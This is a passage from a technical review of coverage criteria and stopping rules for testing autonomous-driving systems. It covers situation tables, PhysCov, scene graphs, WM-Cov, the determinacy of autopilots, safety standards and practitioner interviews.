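Almost all the evidence for neuron coverage and surprise on steering models comes from tests on single images. A criterion can do well on these tests and still miss a constant steering bias of half a degree. The bias would appear on ordinary daytime frames, which have low surprise scores and add little coverage, and DeepTest's lenient rule would pass all of them.

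Offline tests can also flag failures that would not lead to bad driving. Byun and colleagues' manifold coverage was good at selecting Udacity images that revealed a steering failure, but no car acted on those outputs. Ul Haq and colleagues found that offline failures usually lead to bad driving, but they averaged the error over a whole drive, and a single bad frame is much weaker evidence that a car would drive badly.

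The monitor experiments come closer to the test that these criteria need, because they use images from drives with known outcomes. A researcher could test surprise the same way by having a steering model drive a few hundred simulated roads, scoring every frame, and checking whether the car strays more often on the roads with the highest scores. Including mutants would show whether the score also responds to faults on familiar roads.

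Such experiments are slow. Ul Haq and colleagues needed about 350 hours of simulation for just over 700 scenarios. Adding off-centre views to a recorded test set is a quicker first step, as Codevilla and colleagues' results with three cameras suggest. Each added view needs a new steering angle, like those Nvidia calculated for Dave-2's shifted images.

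## Coverage of driving situations and the decision to stop testing

A tester can also count the situations a car has driven through instead of the neurons activated in its network. This requires no access to the network, so it works on Dave-2, a modular stack or a supplier's sealed system. It also suits closed-loop testing, where each test is a whole drive. Gaps in the situations covered are easier to act on than uncovered neurons. If no drive has included a cyclist at night, an engineer knows what to test next, which is rarely clear from an uncovered neuron.

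### Dividing up the driving conditions

The targets come from the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, in which a driving system is meant to work. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, describe one way to organise these conditions, a six-layer model from the PEGASUS project that runs from road geometry to weather. The tester turns each condition into a parameter and divides it into values or intervals, for example like this:

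| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Road | motorway, country road, city street, junction, roundabout |
| Weather | dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow |
| Light | day, low sun, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Speed (km/h) | 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–90, 90–130 |
| Vehicle ahead | none, steady, braking, cutting in, stopped |
| Others on the road | none, pedestrian, cyclist, group, animal |

Six parameters with five values each give $5^6$, or 15,625, combinations, and two more such parameters would raise this to 390,625. Ul Haq and colleagues' simulations took about half an hour per scenario, so running each of the 15,625 combinations once would take almost 11 months. One run of each is rarely enough. *7.5 Coverage*, a chapter of ASAM's OpenSCENARIO standard for describing test drives, gives the example of requiring at least 50 runs of each combination, which would take about 45 years.

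Testers therefore usually aim for less coverage. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, most coverage arguments consider one factor at a time, or at most two or three together. The table contains 15 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each, or 375 pairs of values. Each drive covers 15 of these, so 25 well-chosen drives can cover them all if every combination is possible. But those drives cover only 25 of the 125 combinations of any three parameters. If the car fails only when it meets a cyclist on a wet road in low sun, the 25 drives have a one in five chance of including that case.

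Some combinations are impossible, such as a roundabout at 120 km/h, and the tester has to remove them or the score can never reach 100%. The program can also behave differently within a single interval. In the five-line braking program, the rule changed at 50 km/h, in the middle of the 40–60 interval, so a single test at 45 km/h would cover the interval and miss the bug.

Random driving fills the table of situations very unevenly. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that the ten built-in maps of the CARLA simulator contain only two roundabouts, so random routes seldom include one. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a framework that counts how often each situation has occurred and generates the next batch of tests to even out the counts. This is good for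 finding rare failures, but the failure rate in such a test set is a poor measure of the risk on real roads, where dry motorways are far more common than snowy roundabouts.

That framework defines a situation as the configuration before the simulation starts, and what happens next depends partly on the car. Li and colleagues describe how a car can pass such a test by luck. Two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed, and they can collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If their distances to that point differ by more than 10 metres, the car under test avoids a collision even if it ignores the other car. A table of situations would still record "merge with another car arriving" as covered. Li and colleagues therefore want tests in which the car fails unless it changes its speed.

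### PhysCov: the space a car can reach

Fixed intervals for weather or traffic treat every object in a scene alike, but a lorry 35 metres ahead matters much more at 90 km/h than at 36 km/h. Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum (2023), in *PhysCov*, use the car's own motion to decide which parts of the surroundings count. Their method works as follows:

1. Take the car's sensor readings at one moment, along with its state, such as its speed.
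2. Calculate the region that the car could physically reach from that state.
3. Ignore everything outside this region, because it is less relevant to what the car does next.
4. Describe what remains with a simple geometric approximation, which serves as a signature of the moment.
5. Treat moments with the same signature as equivalent. Each new signature raises coverage.

Suppose the tester looks two seconds ahead and the car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second it can travel at most $10\times2+\tfrac12\times2\times2^2=24$ metres, so a lorry 35 metres ahead lies outside the region. From 25 metres per second it can travel 54 metres, so the lorry lies inside. The same street therefore produces different signatures at these two speeds, but adding a building 80 metres away would change neither signature.

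The approximation determines how many signatures are possible. If it recorded the free distance in five directions and rounded each to one of four ranges, there would be $4^5$, or 1,024, possible signatures. Ten directions would give more than a million. A finer approximation separates more situations but takes more computation, and it can make almost every frame look new, as DeepGauge's top-k patterns did on ImageNet.

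Hildebrandt and colleagues applied PhysCov to two driving systems in two different simulators and report a high positive correlation between coverage and the number of crashes found. Most of the evidence for neuron coverage, by contrast, concerns errors on single images. As with neuron coverage, the correlation is most convincing when the test sets being compared are the same size.

A geometric signature also omits some of what a camera-based network reacts to. A pedestrian and a post at the same distance may have the same signature, as may a dry road and one with a strong reflection. A tester of a steering model would still need separate coverage targets for light, weather and object type.

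### Describing a scene as a graph

Tables of parameters are awkward when the number of road users varies, because three cars need more columns than two. A graph avoids this by using a node for each road user and an edge for each relationship between two of them. *S3C* (2024) takes a similar approach, using the spatial relationships in a scene to measure how well a dataset covers critical driving scenarios.

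Mühlenstädt and Bause build such graphs from a map and a list of positions. They first make a graph of the lanes, showing which lanes continue into others, which run side by side and which run in opposite directions. For each pair of road users, they then trace a path along the lanes from one to the other. If the path only continues forwards, one road user is following the other. If it includes one step to a lane running alongside, they are neighbours, and if it includes one step to an oncoming lane, they are opposite each other. Distance limits keep the graph manageable. For example, a leading vehicle counts up to 100 metres away, but an oncoming vehicle that has already passed counts only up to 10 metres behind.

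The second phase removes relationships that the graph already expresses indirectly. If car A follows car B and car B follows car C, no edge between A and C is needed. The program first adds edges for vehicles that follow one another, then for neighbours, then for oncoming vehicles, starting with the shortest distances within each type. It leaves out an edge if a short path already connects the two road users.

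To measure coverage, Mühlenstädt and Bause draw small graphs of typical situations by hand, which they call archetypes. One archetype might have two cars in the same lane and a third in the next lane. A program then searches recorded scenes for the same pattern, ignoring any extra cars, and calculates the percentage of the scenes' nodes that the archetypes cover. A low percentage suggests that the archetypes are missing something common on real roads. A tester deciding when to stop would also want to know what share of the archetypes the tests contain.

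The second method needs no hand-drawn patterns. A network converts each graph into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together and unusual ones stand out. This method has the same kinds of settings and blind spots as the novelty measures, but its input is a description of the traffic instead of pixels.

Mühlenstädt and Bause tried both methods on recorded traffic from the Argoverse 2 dataset and simulated traffic from CARLA. They calculated how much of the traffic the archetypes covered and looked for structure among the converted graphs. Neither measure includes a driving system's failures, so the study shows that graphs can organise traffic, but not that covering more of them finds more faults. The graphs also describe positions and lanes, not appearance, so they represent a white lorry against a bright sky with the same node as any other lorry.

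### Conflict types and the spread of a test suite

The targets can also be based on what goes wrong on roads. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types of conflict from a large American study of everyday driving, such as leaving the road to the right or turning across another vehicle's path. People label a small number of ten-second scenes, and a vision-language model learns from them to label many more. A much smaller model then learns to predict the same labels from features that the car's perception system has already calculated, so it needs little enough computation to run on large amounts of driving.

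SCOUT shows which kinds of conflict are missing from a dataset, but its labels record what the car encountered, not whether it drove well. Its small model, like surprise scores, can also miss objects that are barely represented in the perception features.

Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, measure the diversity and coverage of a whole test suite. They describe each simulated drive by features such as the number of right turns and the total angle of the bends. They group similar features, take one from each group and keep the combination that best predicts whether the car fails. They then place every drive on a two-dimensional map, with failures towards one side and successes towards the other where possible. The spread of the points measures diversity, and the share of the map they fill measures coverage.

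These scores correlated strongly with the number of bugs found, while the other diversity measures compared had zero, weak or inconsistent correlations. Part of this advantage may arise because the method chooses features that predict failures in the same tests it then scores, so the map already contains information about the bugs. A fairer test would choose the features on one driving system and measure the correlation on another.

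*Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) uses the same kind of map and sets its limits from the smallest and largest feature values in the test suite. If no drive includes a bend sharper than 60 degrees, sharper bends lie outside the map, so their absence does not lower the score. The paper suggests basing the limits on the operational design domain instead.

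Bug and crash counts need checking before anyone uses them to judge a criterion. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis that found other vehicles had caused 151 of 192 accidents generated by the tool AV-Fuzzer. In another case, 52 accidents generated by the tool DoppelTest included only four distinct ones. A criterion can correlate well with the number of accidents because it gives higher scores to tests with reckless traffic.

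Coverage can also fall as tests become more challenging. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) simulated one to five pedestrians beside a straight 99-metre road. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian stepped in front of the car while it could still avoid a collision. When there were few pedestrians, those that made better decisions produced a greater number of interesting tests but covered fewer situations. Coverage fell because each test ended as soon as it became interesting, which left less time for other situations to arise. A tester who judged the pedestrians by coverage alone would have chosen the ones that produced fewer interesting tests.

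### WM-Cov: did the requested situation actually happen?

In newer simulators, a generative model called a world model produces the surroundings as the car drives. A tester can ask for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only vehicles. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between the conditions a tester requested, those that occurred, and those that occurred in a valid run. A crash is not valid evidence if a broken map or impossible physics caused it.

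They describe each run $\tau$ in six dimensions: driving conditions, type of interaction, level of risk, behaviour, type of failure and validity. For one dimension $d$ with a set of possible values $\Omega_d$, the coverage of a set of runs $T$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_d(T)=\frac{|\{\phi_d(\tau):\tau\in T\}\cap\Omega_d|}{|\Omega_d|},$$

where $\phi_d(\tau)$ is the run's value in that dimension. Pairwise coverage, $\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{pair}}$, is the same share for combinations of values from selected pairs of dimensions. The total is

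$$\mathrm{Cov}(T)=\alpha\sum_d w_d\,\mathrm{Cov}_d(T)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{pair}}(T).$$

The weights $w_d$ add up to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between single values and pairs.

Suppose driving situations are described by two dimensions with three values each: interaction (car ahead, cut-in or pedestrian) and risk (low, medium or high). One run has a car ahead at low risk, and another has a cut-in at high risk. Each dimension is then two-thirds covered, but the runs cover only two of the nine pairs. With $\alpha=0.5$ and equal weights, the total is 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.222, or 0.44. A third run with a pedestrian at medium risk fully covers both dimensions, but raises the total only to 0.67 because six pairs are still missing.

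Cui and colleagues tested ways of choosing 100 events from a pool of 1,219 that a traffic simulator had produced. The pool contained 230 valid failures, 299 other valid dangerous events and 690 artefacts, which are apparent failures caused by the simulation.

| How the events were chosen | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
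| Highest risk score | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov's combined score | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Choosing 100 events for coverage alone found 17 valid failures, hardly more than choosing at random, even though the type of failure is one of the dimensions covered. A random 100 events would contain about 19 valid failures on average, so 17 is no improvement. The two selections also have almost the same coverage scores. In a second pool, which Cui and colleagues built to imitate the output of a world model, choosing for coverage found 47 valid failures, compared with 71 for random choice and 76 for the combined score.

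The combined score adds up coverage, risk and realism, and subtracts penalties for repetition and likely artefacts. It found 99 failures, but the risk score alone found 100, so this result is not evidence for coverage. Coverage adds variety, since the combined selection covers about two and a half times as much as the risk-based one. The combined score can also avoid artefacts more easily because it receives an artefact score for every event. Cui and colleagues checked the labels by reviewing a sample of 141 events. The review confirmed which ones were artefacts, but the complete labels matched in only 41% of cases, mostly because of disagreement over duplicates.

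The distinction between requested and actual conditions is useful regardless of these results. Cui and colleagues made 360 requests to DriveArena, a simulator with a world model, and 304 produced complete runs. Longer runs failed more often. The driving system UniAD completed 84 of 90 runs of 5 seconds but only 58 of 90 runs of 7.5 seconds. In one condition, 7.5 seconds under a cloudy sky, it produced no driving response at all, but a tester counting requests would have marked that condition as covered.

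*WM-Cov* also proposes a rule for when to stop testing. Over a recent window of runs, coverage must have almost stopped rising, new types of valid failure must have become rare, and the estimate of the failure probability must have a narrow enough margin of error. There must also be few artefacts and no gaps in the required conditions. In the constructed pool, this rule ended testing after 66 runs with the combined selection and after 109 with selection for coverage alone.

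The tester sets all these limits, and the margin of error is the hardest to satisfy. If a campaign stops after 66 independent, representative runs without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 4.4% per run at 95% confidence. The coverage curve can flatten long before the tests provide useful evidence about rare crashes.

### Passing from one state and failing from the next

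A single drive passes through many states, and a coverage score usually counts all of them as tested. Li and colleagues object that this assumes a property they call determinacy. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second brakes for an obstacle and stops safely. While braking, it slows to 27.5 metres per second at some distance from the obstacle. If the autopilot is determinate, a new test that starts at that speed and distance will continue in the same way and also end safely.

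Braking at a constant rate meets this condition. At 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs $30^2/(2\times5)=90$ metres to stop. After 14.4 metres it has slowed to 27.5 metres per second and has 75.6 metres left before it stops, the same distance as a car that starts braking at 27.5 metres per second.

Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots, four modular and four end-to-end. Seven were not determinate when braking, and none of the eight was determinate when accelerating. Apollo, a modular system, needed 26.0 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the test started at that speed than when it started at 30 and slowed to 27.5. For Autoware, also modular, the difference was 22.1 metres. A test that starts at the higher speed can therefore pass while one that starts partway through the same drive ends in a crash.

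At a simulated junction, CARLA's built-in autopilot also crashed when a test began partway through a run it had completed safely. In the original run, it started at 5 metres per second, accelerated to 6.3 metres per second over the first 2.7 metres, crossed in front of an approaching car and stopped safely behind a stationary one. When Li and colleagues started a new test from the 2.7-metre point at the same speed, with the approaching car where it had been at that moment, the autopilot accelerated more gently and collided with the approaching car.

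One possible explanation is that position and speed do not describe the whole state. A car that starts a test at a given speed still has to apply its brakes, while a car already braking at that speed does not. At 27.5 metres per second, a car travels 26 metres in just under one second, about as long as a delay before full braking would last. If this is the reason, the autopilot might be determinate once the state includes the brakes. The objection would still apply to most coverage scores, because they define their cells by quantities such as speed and distance, not brake pressure.

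A second assumption is that a car which passes a hard test will also pass easier ones. Li and colleagues call this rationality, and five of the eight autopilots violated it, including all four end-to-end systems. They passed a test with another vehicle close by but failed an easier one with the vehicle further away. These failures made up between 1.7% and 7.3% of cases in the tests where they occurred. A tester who divides distance into intervals and tests only the most difficult value in each will miss them.

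Li and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to design autopilots so that they can be tested. One fixed function should calculate each step from the current state, so that restarting from any point gives the same continuation. The autopilot should also choose consistently between waiting and going, so that passing the hardest case guarantees the easier ones. Testing would then take far fewer runs:

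1. For a given starting speed and distance, find the hardest case that the car can still handle. The approaching vehicle drives at the speed limit and the vehicle ahead is stationary.
2. If the car passes, count all easier cases from the same start as passed.
3. Start from the greatest distance at which the manoeuvre begins, and count the later states of the drive as passed too.
4. Repeat this at the ends of each speed interval instead of at every speed.

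For example, if a car needs three seconds to reach the conflict point and the speed limit is 15 metres per second, the approaching vehicle must be at least 45 metres away. A rational autopilot that succeeds at 45 metres will also succeed at 60. Step 4 also requires that a faster start never makes the car arrive later. A few cases between the tested speeds remain uncovered, but the tester can calculate their share, which gives a coverage score with a clear meaning.

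The remedy is limited to short manoeuvres with one conflicting vehicle, and it does not cover bad weather or perception errors. It is also hardest to apply to end-to-end systems, which are becoming more common. Li and colleagues say it is difficult to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality by design in such a system. A tester can still use their idea without redesigning the car, by restarting a few successful drives from intermediate states and checking whether the results agree.

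### What standards ask for

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as a camera system mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. It groups scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from the known hazardous scenarios and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test them. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions.

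None of these documents sets a percentage of neurons or situations that every car must cover, so the developer has to choose the targets and justify them. Mühlenstädt and Bause describe ISO 21448 and UL 4600 as frameworks for coverage analysis, and Li and colleagues call them conceptual frameworks.

A tester cannot list unknown situations in advance, so even 100% coverage of a list does not show what the list leaves out. The tester can estimate this gap indirectly from how often new types of situation still turn up. If 100 of 10,000 randomly recorded situations were each the only one of their type, a standard statistical estimate is that about 1% of further situations will be of an unseen type. That estimate depends on how finely the tester divides situations into types, and it does not show which unseen types are dangerous.

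Targets based on crash rates are easier to state but very hard to test. Nvidia puts the human rate at one fatality every one to ten million hours of driving and notes that developers often demand a rate ten times lower. At the stricter end, the target is one fatality every 100 million hours. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million hours without a fatality. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating safety statistically would take more than 11 billion miles of driving, about 65 times the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by the end of 2025.

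### How companies decide they have tested enough

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. None described a single rule for when to stop testing. To decide when an individual stage is finished, they combine requirements set beforehand, measures of performance and coverage, and engineering experience. Two also said that time and resources affect how much testing gets done.

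To evaluate the whole system, the companies look at collisions, success rates, scenario coverage, certification results and regulations. Two interviewees described a form of saturation, in which a release depends on whether the car has driven far enough and still behaves as expected. One company releases its system in stages, each with a mileage target. Another interviewee regards certification tests as the minimum and human crash statistics as the higher standard.

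This resembles *WM-Cov*'s stopping rule but leaves much more to judgement. One interviewee's company organises its evidence into a formal safety argument, yet still finds it hard to define "safe enough" in the argument's top-level claim. The interviewees also had no established way to tell when scenario coverage is sufficient. They described adding scenarios taken from recorded drives or generated by AI, but adding scenarios does not show how much is still missing.

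Some failures occur only occasionally, even when conditions seem identical, and the interviewees knew of no good general solution. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in open autopilots. If a car can pass a test and then fail the same test, one successful run is weak evidence that the situation is safe, which is a good reason for repetition targets like ASAM's 50 runs.

The interviews covered only nine people, and the researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts. Liao and colleagues surveyed a larger group of 100 practitioners and researchers. In the follow-up questions, 30.14% of responses named a lack of comprehensive testing criteria as a problem. The published percentages fit a total of 73 responses rather than all 100 people surveyed, and 22 of those responses raised the point, including 14 from researchers. More responses mentioned too few rare cases (58.90%)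 or the gap between simulation and real driving (50.68%).

Respondents' complaints about criteria were mostly about testing whole systems. They said that system-level tests show that something went wrong but not which part caused it. One pointed out that a car can keep its collision rate low by often braking hard, which makes the ride unpleasant and may cause other road users to run into it. Covering more situations would not solve either problem, because both concern how the tester judges and explains the result.

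Song and colleagues' interviewees evaluate tests by collisions, scenario coverage, success and fault rates, accuracy, interventions and comfort. Neuron coverage and surprise are not among their measures. In the survey, 90% of the people who test whole modular systems use black-box methods, which ignore internal values. Half of those who test end-to-end systems reported grey-box testing, with partial access to the system. Liao and colleagues suggest that some of them may check the network's intermediate activations during simulation. Of the practices in either study, this is the closest to the criteria researchers have developed since DeepXplore.
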